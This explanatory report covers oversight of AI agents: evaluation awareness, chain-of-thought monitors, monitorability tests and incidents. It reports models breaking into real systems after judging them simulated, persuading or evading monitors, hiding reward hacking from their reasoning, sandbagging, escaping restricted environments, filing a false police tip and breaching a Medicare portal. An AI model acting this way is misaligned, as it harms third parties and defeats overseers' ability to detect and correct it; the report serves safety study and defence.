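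Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test of its conduct, the test will make it look safer than it is. A simulation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that correctly concludes that nothing around it is real may take actions it would avoid on the real internet.

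AISI's results contain signs of both problems. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which they were, so its 32% delivery rate may overstate what it would do outside a simulation. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise it had been given. In only 2% of its runs did Mythos 5 raise the possibility that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Newer Anthropic models did so much more often, and they are also the models with the low attack rates. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence whether those models have become safer or better at recognising this kind of test.

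A model may recognise a test without writing about it, so discarding every run in which it mentions a test could still leave runs in which it recognised one. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise had been for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment. The question may have prompted that conclusion, so the figure doesn't show what the model had recognised while working. In an earlier study of whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI found that all the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when prompted to.

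Anthropic gives more credit to training. Its evidence comes from an experiment with two versions of a model that started from the same point, midway through Mythos 5's training. One became the released Mythos 5, and the other received more exercises in respecting limits, such as tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the other about 2.8. Because the two versions shared a starting point, the extra training is the most likely reason for the difference.

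That is good evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning in tests. It is weaker evidence about conduct elsewhere, because the scores came from simulated scenarios and the extra training could also have made the model better at spotting them. AISI and Anthropic hold fairly close positions on why the newer models improved, although XenoSpectrum presents them as disagreeing. AISI accepts that better training may partly explain the improvement, and Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests and behave better in them. The evidence so far supports some real improvement, but its size is unknown.

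More realistic simulations would help, and AISI is working on them. They would not remove the problem entirely, because models also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use showed signs of simulation awareness. If a model is more reckless when it thinks nothing is real, even a rare mistake of this kind could matter across millions of tasks.

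### Why Anthropic's tests gave no warning

Anthropic tests its models for misalignment before release, but it admits that this testing did not reveal a problem as severe as the one in its own incidents. It had never run a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. It also had not been closely tracking biased reasoning, a tendency it now considers central to the Mythos 5 case.

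Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of the exercises in respecting limits and one without them. It also penalised the second version for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. That version did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and some weak evidence suggested that the exercises made models lazy, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake that likely contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

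Anthropic had seen this kind of behaviour before but misjudged how far it could go. Its reports on earlier models had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness, including a case in which Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to a computer's processes to search for user credentials.

Tests can give a warning once testers know what to look for. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in its new simulated attacks before the model's public release, and *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more unsanctioned activity than from OpenAI's earlier models. Anthropic has added a misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests and is adapting other tests to cover impossible tasks, runs of thousands of turns and groups of agents. It expects that other gaps remain.

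### Forecasting kinds of harm and their frequency

Nobody can list an agent's exact steps in advance, so it is more realistic to forecast the kinds of harm it may cause. The previous incidents suggest asking beforehand which accounts, passwords and money the agent could get hold of, whose consent it might seek, and who might lose out. For the petition agent, these questions would quickly reveal the risks of misleading appeals, messages to people who have unsubscribed, and fake supporters. The campaigners can forbid all of these without predicting which newsletter the agent will write to.

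A list like this gives no probabilities, and a long enough one would discourage anyone from using an agent. To decide which risks deserve attention, people need estimates of how often they occur. Researchers can split the estimate into how often an agent gets into a dangerous situation and how often it misbehaves once there. Suppose one task in 1,000 leaves an agent stuck but with a forbidden way out, and the agent takes it 60% of the time. Then 600 runs in a million will go wrong. Researchers can measure how often agents misbehave with a few hundred runs by restarting a transcript from a critical point, as both AISI and Anthropic did, instead of waiting for the situation to arise. Less is known about how often dangerous situations arise. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions in its simulations occur in real use.

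In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues published a method for forecasting behaviour too rare to turn up in ordinary tests. For each of many test questions, it estimates the chance of a harmful response, even if that chance is tiny. The highest chance found rises in a regular way as the number of questions grows, so researchers can extend the trend to far more questions than they have tried. This suits a chatbot that will receive millions of similar questions. Long agent tasks are harder to forecast because each action changes the situation the agent acts in next. This kind of extrapolation also cannot account for a situation absent from the test questions, such as an exercise connected to the internet by mistake.

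### Limits on what an agent can reach

Another response is to reduce the need for prediction. If an agent has no internet connection, its operator does not have to work out which websites it might attack. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI insists that test environments must now prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. AISI also reports that it paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident. By the start of October, it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. It has since resumed most of its testing.

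The same principle applies to everyday agents. If PocketOS's access token had worked only on the staging environment, the agent could have made the same wrong guess without touching customer data. An operator can choose such limits by asking what damage each permission would allow, which is usually easier than predicting what the agent will do with it. But limits can also fail, as the configuration error in Anthropic's tests showed.

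Some products use a more flexible limit, in which another program checks each action before it happens. This brings back part of the prediction problem, because the program has to recognise harmful actions. Anthropic checked what Claude Code's auto mode, a filter of this kind, would have done in its incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that model's attack looked like an ordinary hacking exercise. A high blocking rate may stop an attack even if some actions get through. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again.

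Tight limits also make an agent less useful, and a hacking test without internet access may underestimate what a model can do. This trade-off is harder for the campaigners using the petition agent. They can cap its budget and stop it from opening new accounts, but it has to write to people to collect signatures, and it needs the same permission to send a misleading email as an honest one. Limits on access therefore do much less to prevent manipulation than to prevent break-ins.

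### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take the case for limits further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They sort AI systems into five levels by how much a person controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model first chooses between paths that programmers have laid out, then decides how to use a tool, and then, as a multi-step agent, decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, the model writes and runs new code. They argue that nobody should develop systems that can do this "beyond predefined constraints", because complete freedom to do so could let a system override human control.

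They argue more broadly that risk grows as people hand over control. A model that gets a fact wrong in a chat produces one bad answer, but an agent may choose the wrong tool because of the mistake and build further steps on the result. They also point out that some benefits grow with autonomy, since a more autonomous assistant needs less guidance. They think semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, balance risk and benefit better, though this depends on the task and on what the human does.

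The proposal is hard to apply. Programming agents already write and run new code, which is most of their value, and they usually do so under some constraint, such as a restricted set of files. The ban covers almost nothing if any constraint is enough to make an agent semi-autonomous, but it may cover products that millions of people use if the constraints have to be reliable. Agents can also do serious harm without the highest level of autonomy. Deleting PocketOS's data took a single command, and the petition agent could mislead thousands of people with only an email tool.

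Keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee much control either. Someone who has to approve 1,400 actions will probably stop reading them carefully, and some uses leave no time to ask. Mitchell and colleagues themselves mention an agent that helps a blind person on a busy staircase, which would be of little use if it needed permission for every instruction. A developer that holds back may also lose customers to one that does not. This is a reason to apply any restriction to all developers, but not necessarily a reason to have no restrictions. Anthropic, which builds highly autonomous agents, supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing AI development so that safety research has time to catch up.

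These objections count more against banning a whole class of systems than against the paper's central worry, that a system could override the people in charge of it. Developers could address much of that worry by preventing an agent from changing its own permissions, however freely it works within them. The petition agent could then write a program to sort its mailing list, but could not use it to raise its own budget or switch off the approval step for payments.

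## Reading an agent's reasoning to find out what it is doing

Suppose the petition agent emails 4,000 supporters to say that signatures close at midnight. The email looks the same whether the deadline is real or the agent made it up. The agent's chain of thought may show which is true, because an agent that invents a deadline might first write that none exists but that urgency brings in more signatures. Nobody at the campaign group has time to read all of the agent's reasoning, so developers increasingly have another AI model read it.

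### How a reasoning monitor works

A reasoning monitor is usually an ordinary language model prompted with part or all of the agent's transcript and a question, such as whether the agent is cheating on its task. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, compares monitors given only the chain of thought, only the actions (tool calls, their results and the final answer), or the whole transcript. In practice, OpenAI generally gives its monitors the whole transcript.

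The question put to the monitor has to be specific enough for its answer to be right or wrong. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent receives a copy of the company's own code, a realistic programming task, and an instruction to carry out a malicious task alongside it. The monitor, which is not shown the malicious instruction, has to judge whether the agent's run contains credible signs of sabotage.

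Some monitors give a yes-or-no verdict on a run, and others score how suspicious it looks. With a score, the developer has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but interrupts more legitimate work, so researchers often fix the rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic and then measure how much misbehaviour the monitor catches.

A live monitor checks an action before it takes effect and can block it. An offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards. The harm may already have happened by then, but people can still investigate. In Anthropic's offline system, Claude Opus 4.8 screens the transcripts and a second filter narrows down what it flags.

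### Why the reasoning might be informative

A model doesn't have to write down everything it computes, but on a hard enough problem it needs the chain of thought to carry out the computation. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) rely on this point in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, and add that on an easy task the chain of thought may be a rationalisation added afterwards.

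OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that helps the model reach a good final answer. If developers never penalise the reasoning itself, this training does not directly reward the model for leaving out incriminating steps.

An agent's written reasoning can be useful without being complete. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Any monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow the reasoning. But complete reasoning in French doesn't help a monitor that can't read French. OpenAI therefore measures whether a given monitor can predict something about the agent's behaviour, rather than whether the text faithfully reflects the model's inner workings, which may be impossible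 to measure.

### OpenAI's three kinds of test

To evaluate a monitor, researchers have to know what the agent did without relying on the agent's own account. OpenAI's December 2025 framework does this with intervention, process and outcome-property tests, comprising 13 evaluations across 24 test environments.

An intervention test changes one thing in the prompt and compares the agent's behaviour with and without the change. For example, researchers might add a note to a multiple-choice question saying that a Stanford professor favours answer D. If the agent then picks D far more often, the hint must have caused some of those answers, and the monitor should find signs of the hint's influence in the reasoning. More realistic versions add a patient's self-diagnosis to a medical case, or a user's opinion about who was at fault in a personal quarrel.

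Process tests use maths and physics problems that have only a few known solutions, and human experts list the theorems each solution requires. An agent that gets a hard-to-guess answer right has almost certainly used one of these solutions, so the monitor should be able to find that solution in the agent's reasoning.

In an outcome-property test, researchers infer the agent's behaviour from the result. If a programming task is impossible and the agent's code still passes every check, the agent must have subverted the checks. In other tasks, all the agent's tools fail, and researchers see whether it admits that it could not do the job. These tests come closest to what an overseer wants to know, but their labels can be wrong because a task that looks impossible may have a clever, legitimate solution.

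OpenAI scores monitors with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of runs without misbehavior that it doesn't flag. Suppose an agent cheats in 40 of 200 runs. If the monitor flags 34 of those 40 (85%) and doesn't flag 144 of the other 160 (90%), its g-mean² is the product of the two rates, 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 160 of the 200 runs, but its g-mean² would be zero. Flipping a coin would score 0.25. Neither rate depends directly on how often the agent cheats, so researchers can compare scores for an agent that cheats constantly with scores for one that seldom does.

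Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. In an example from Guan and colleagues' paper, an agent picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must have caused at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or about 71%, and a monitor that flags this share gets full marks for detection. But the agent actually followed the hint in 80 of every 85, or 94%, so a monitor can get full marks while missing many cases.

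### What OpenAI found

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and those that saw everything generally did best. Monitors also did better when the agent reasoned for longer, which is useful because the operator can often choose how long a model reasons.

Larger models can do more of their work without writing it down. To measure the effect, OpenAI trained a series of models over a hundredfold range of computing power. A small model that reasoned at length could match the ability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Using the small model takes more computing and slightly reduces ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The evidence is thin, since OpenAI trained each model only once and a medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

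More reinforcement learning harmed monitorability less than many researchers had feared. In two large training runs, it rose early and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip midway through the training of GPT-5.1 Codex Max, a programming model. Monitorability largely rose and fell with the length of the reasoning.

One worrying result in the original paper, that monitorability fell late in training on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), turned out to be a measurement error. Guan and colleagues later found that the model was hardly sandbagging by then, so the test mostly measured noise. They have released a corrected method and used it to add results to the system cards (the safety reports that accompany models) for GPT-5.4 Thinking and three earlier models. OpenAI has promised to include such results in the system cards for its future frontier reasoning models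 for as long as it relies on this kind of monitoring.

The researchers also tried asking agents follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". This helped mainly because the monitor could read the new reasoning that the question produced, and the agents' answers alone helped less. An operator who questions an agent and sees only its reply therefore misses the reasoning, which is more informative.

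Two of the weak results matter particularly for agents that deal with people. Monitors were very bad at detecting when a model had sided with a user in a personal quarrel because the user was the one asking. They also missed real cases in which an agent with broken tools claimed to have finished its task. Guan and colleagues suggest that monitors miss this kind of lie because it takes no planning. The same is true of a false deadline in a petition email. Reasoning monitors are likely to work better against harms that need many careful steps, such as a break-in, than against a single misleading sentence.

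The tests can detect some deliberate damage. When OpenAI trained a model to write uninformative reasoning, the model's scores dropped sharply. When OpenAI penalised mentions of three topics, scores fell on only one of the 13 tests. A developer who ran a handful of tests could easily miss such a narrow problem.

### Legibility and coverage

OpenAI's tests take a lot of work to build, and many of them need an agent that misbehaves. Emmons and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose a method that takes less work, in which a language model reads a chain of thought and gives it two scores from 0 to 4. The legibility score measures whether a person can follow the text, and the coverage score measures whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Complete reasoning in a secret code would score 0 for legibility but could still score 4 for coverage. Coverage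 would be low, and legibility high, for a fluent essay that skips the decisive calculation.

They score only hard problems that the model solved, because a correct answer shows that the necessary reasoning took place somewhere. To check the method, they spoiled good chains of thought by encoding them or removing steps, and the scores fell as expected. They then rated five models on difficult science, maths and puzzle questions. Average legibility ranged from 97% to nearly 100% of the maximum score, and average coverage from 95% to 99%. There were occasional lapses, such as when GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave answers that its reasoning had never mentioned.

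These high scores are encouraging, but they come from exam questions that gave the models no reason to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues say the method can give early warning of decline but cannot replace tests against a model that tries to evade its monitor. A high score also doesn't mean that the reasoning is sound. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer it was attacking did not exist, and this argument was easy to follow and led directly to the model's next action.

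### Training that hides or restores the evidence

A developer who sees a model reasoning about how to cheat may want to penalise that reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally affected the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning a reward through a shortcut the designers did not intend.

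Over the run, signs of such shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words associated with them became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone tracking only those words would have wrongly concluded that cheating had more than halved. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

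In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was one small run, and the model never became a product, but the mechanism is simple enough that it could easily recur.

Pressure to be brief can also remove evidence. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS 120B to shorten its reasoning and then rated that reasoning for legibility and coverage. On a set of hard science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

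They then tried to reverse the damage with further training. For each prompt, the system samples several chains of thought, each with the output that followed it. It rewards a chain of thought according to how much likelier its own output is after that text than after the sampled texts on average:

reward = log P(output | prompt, its own reasoning) − log [average of P(output | prompt, reasoning) over all the samples]

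The paper also divides this by the length of the output. Vague reasoning that would fit every output earns no reward. Training concentrates on the least informative samples. A further penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given text, since it could otherwise score well by developing a private code. The reward does not include any monitor's verdict, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor.

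On the shortened model, this recovered 56% of the loss on the science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24%. The researchers also worked with a small model they had trained to cheat on programming tasks while evading a monitor. The g-mean² values below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Version of the cheating model | Cheating caught | False alarms | g-mean² |
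|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| Repaired without the further penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |
| Repaired with the full method | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |

The version without the penalty scores better on g-mean², but it would flag one honest run in five. Most overseers would probably prefer the full method, particularly if they had many runs to check. The full method also produced the most honest solutions. Even so, the monitor missed more than 60% of the cheating.

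Longer reasoning does not explain the improvement. When the researchers simply rewarded the model for writing more, until its reasoning was about as long as with the full method, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating. OpenAI found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, but this experiment suggests that adding length alone does not help much.

### Reasoning that persuades the monitor

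Google's accident removed the evidence from the text, whereas Mythos 5 left plenty of text that was misleading. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument. The most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Every other model they compared on this question also gave invalid arguments, but less often.

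Many attacks also contained no obvious warning. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so a monitor that relied on such reasoning would have missed the rest.

Anthropic tested how its offline monitor would have handled the company's own incidents. In the PyPI case, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated and the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the instructions, tool calls and results, the same monitor did better, flagging about 50%.

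But hiding the reasoning from the monitor does not always help. The internal research model, which broke into other systems after losing its target, eventually noticed that it was causing harm and wrote this in its reasoning. The monitor caught the incident when it could read the reasoning but missed it when it saw only the actions, possibly because the transcript gave little other sign of harm. With Opus 4.7, the monitor flagged about half of the actions during the attack.

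A developer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate whenever either version raises an alarm, though this would cause more false alarms. The monitor could also assess the evidence before it reads the agent's interpretation. Anthropic found support for this idea when it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident without the surrounding transcript. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

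Anthropic's new live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour when it tested them on the incidents, which shows that a monitor can detect such conduct in time to stop it. But Anthropic had built them specifically to detect escapes from test environments. Detection would be harder with a more general monitor, or if the misconduct were of a kind that nobody had thought of.

Asking an agent what it is doing is not a reliable substitute for reading its reasoning. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might be causing harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

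### How far overseers can rely on it

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call reading a model's reasoning a unique opportunity for AI safety. They also warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile, so they recommend using it alongside other methods. The AISI investigation supports their case. Järviniemi and colleagues say reading the reasoning was crucial to understanding the July incident, even though much of what Mythos 5 wrote was wrong. An investigator can still learn from a false justification why an agent carried on.

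The main alternative, watching only what agents do, also seems to be getting less reliable. In AISI tests described by 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, models tried to leave simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

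Relying on an agent's reasoning is open to objection because researchers have mostly tested this kind of monitoring on tasks where mistakes matter little. They know how often a monitor is right about exam questions, planted hints and impossible programming tasks, because they built those tests with known answers. Nobody yet knows how well these scores predict the detection of serious misconduct, and when a monitor misses something in real use, there may be no record of the failure. OpenAI used only its own models as monitors, which may have favoured its own agents. It also accepts that models may recognise its tests, and that better-behaved models will provide fewer examples of misconduct to learn from.

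Those measurements may also go out of date quickly. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for AISI that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. One of these properties is a model's need to write down its working. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes.

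OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring as developers build more intelligent systems. OpenAI previously found that models are poor at controlling what they write in their reasoning, but the new study finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase that control.

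Both views are largely right, because an alarm is stronger evidence than the absence of one. If an agent writes that it is about to invent a deadline, the campaigners have good reason to stop it. But if the monitor finds nothing, the agent may still have invented the deadline without writing about it, or reasoned its way to the conclusion that the deadline was fair. The campaigners would still need to check some of the emails against the facts.

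## Keeping watch over long tasks, many actions and many agents

The campaigners could check a few emails against the facts in an afternoon. But the petition agent may take thousands of actions over several weeks, and nearly all of them will look like ordinary office work. Someone has to pick out the few that matter, but sometimes no single action looks wrong.

### Harmless steps in a harmful sequence

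A monitor that judges one action at a time can miss manipulation that takes several ordinary steps. Suppose the agent exports the supporter list, looks up people's public social media posts, sorts the list by topic and schedules emails for the following week. Campaign staff do all of these things. But if the petition is about hospital funding and the topic is recent bereavement, the agent is timing its appeals to reach people while they grieve.

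Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives a small real example. Claude used URL shorteners, which turn long web addresses into short ones, to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Creating a short link is normal, so a monitor can recognise the evasion only if it has information about the limits and connects the link to them.

The longer a task runs, the more actions a monitor may have to connect. A run of 200 actions contains 19,900 pairs, and a run of 1,400 contains almost a million. A monitor doesn't have to examine every pair separately, but the two actions it needs to connect may be days apart. Making the monitor more sensitive doesn't solve the problem, because false alarms add up. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, a harmless run of 200 actions has an 87% chance of setting off at least one alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

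Sub-agents split the sequence between several logs. One might search the posts, a second write the emails and a third send them. The second might receive only a list of names and a request to write warmly about hospital care, so its log would contain nothing objectionable. An overseer would have to read the three logs together to see that the agent had picked these people because they were grieving.

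The operator's records also don't cover what happens in other people's systems. The campaign group's log shows which emails the agent sent and which replies came back, but not that a recipient forwarded one to twenty friends or that somebody's son complained to the hospital about it.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful runs while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs, 100 are harmful and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless runs. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore:

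95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need about 42 full working weeks to check them all, and might well start dismissing alarms too quickly after the first few hundred false ones.

Catching more of the harmful runs barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if a monitor caught all 100, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to roughly 0.01%.

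The assumed rate of harm is plausible. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic model card, the company's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). That figure includes only the attempts that the monitoring caught. A long run contains many completions, so the share of runs affected could be higher.

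A second check can make the alarms more useful. If another reviewer looks at every flagged run, again keeping 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones, about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms remain. Nearly half of the remaining alarms are real, but the two checks together miss about ten harmful runs, compared with five for the first check alone. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently, whereas two AI monitors that read the same misleading reasoning may make the same mistake.

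Overseers can also focus on runs where harm is more likely. If one run in 100 is harmful among agents that are stuck on a task and have internet access, about half of the original monitor's alarms will be correct. How many false alarms people can tolerate also depends on what each alarm triggers. The campaigners can put up with many if each one only makes the petition agent wait while someone reads a draft, but not if each one shuts down the campaign.

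### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models covered about 141,000 transcripts. The company relied on AI agents for the search because it wanted to disclose incidents quickly, but the agents missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access.

Anthropic discovered the gap in August, partly because it was gathering transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed set contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

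Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs, sub-agent logs and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Those four incidents involved only seven runs. When incidents are that rare, even a very accurate second stage leaves people with a lot to read. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the transcripts it reviewed, staff would have had to check 9,200 false alarms.

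This is good evidence that Anthropic's records held few other break-ins on the same scale, but weaker evidence about misconduct that the search was not designed to find. A first stage that looks for internet access would miss an agent that did its damage inside the company's own systems. Claude was also reviewing the work of Claude models, and Anthropic's tests had found that a misleading chain of thought could fool its monitors. METR is now investigating the incidents independently, under an agreement that gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it.

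### The Philadelphia tip and the Medicare breach

Less than three weeks after publishing the results of the wide search, Anthropic found another case. On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had been inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of these pages was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in its tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area at the time.

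ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Claude's instructions, which barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. A monitor that checked the model's actions against that list might have let the tip through, because filling in a form isn't obviously destructive. The harm came from the form's purpose and the false statement submitted through it.

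The tip went to spam and never reached homicide detectives. The police have not explained why, so it's hard to say whether a slightly different message would have reached the detectives. The police found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). By then they had held a copy for almost twelve weeks, but it looked like a message from a possible witness.

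The Medicare case also began with an ordinary task. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the server's program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

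OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

| | Philadelphia tip | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 18 July | 19 June |
| Developer had found it | 28 September | By 12 August |
| Developer told the organisation affected | 7 October | 10 September |
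| Days to find it | 72 | At most 54 |
| Days from finding it to telling them | 9 | At least 29 |
| Total days | 81 | 83 |

The total delays are almost the same, but their causes differ. Most of Anthropic's delay came before it knew about the tip, and better monitoring could have shortened that period. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least four weeks before it wrote to the agency, a delay that monitoring would not have prevented. AISI caught its own agent within about three days.

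The warning moved slowly through the government too. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia's staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. A developer can expect this kind of delay if it reports an agent's break-in through the same channel as any security researcher.

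Both companies drew criticism. The Philadelphia police called the delay in their case unacceptable, and Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports that Australian officials were furious. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and for how the company responded.

Anthropic says the cases in its October report, including those on government websites, had minimal effect on the world. The available details support this for the false tip. But the public knows about these cases largely because two companies searched their records and disclosed what they found. A developer that never searches will have no such cases to report and may therefore look safer.

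### Asking a person to approve each action

Many products pause the agent loop before certain actions, show the user the proposed tool call, and carry it out only if the user agrees. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of these permission requests.

That figure doesn't prove that people were careless, because an attentive user would also approve 93% of the requests if 93% were sensible. To measure attention, researchers would have to plant requests that ought to be refused and count how many are approved.

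Evidence from a different task suggests that quite a few would. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewing approval requests poses a similar difficulty, since a user who has seen a hundred harmless requests in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

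Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some experienced users may have become complacent, but at least some seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in, which may be a better use of their attention.

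Approval requests share a weakness with monitors that judge actions one at a time. The request "Schedule 40 emails for Tuesday" doesn't show how the agent chose the 40 people. The campaigners would learn more by approving the text of the email and the rule for selecting recipients, and they would immediately notice a rule like "people who recently lost a relative". Ordinary software would then block any email that departs from the approved text or rule. The campaigners would have only two decisions to make, and could think about both properly, whereas approving each message might mean 4,000 decisions, too many to consider with care.

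Requiring human approval for individual actions would have done little to prevent the Medicare breach, because nobody can approve each action across billions of training runs. Developers need automatic limits and monitors for that kind of work.

### Identifiers, logs and live monitoring

In 2024, researchers led by Alan Chan, who also led the 2023 paper on agentic systems, proposed three ways to make agents more visible: agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. The Philadelphia case is a useful test of all three.

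An agent identifier is information attached to an agent's messages or requests that shows the recipient that the sender is an agent, and ideally who runs it and how to reach them. If the tip sent through the police form had included one, an officer could have discarded the message or called Anthropic the next morning. The software around the model would need to attach the identifier, since the model could omit it. Identifiers would be much less useful against an agent like the one in the AISI incident, which invented names and used Tor. A website could refuse all software without an identifier, but it would then need a reliable way to distinguish agents from people.

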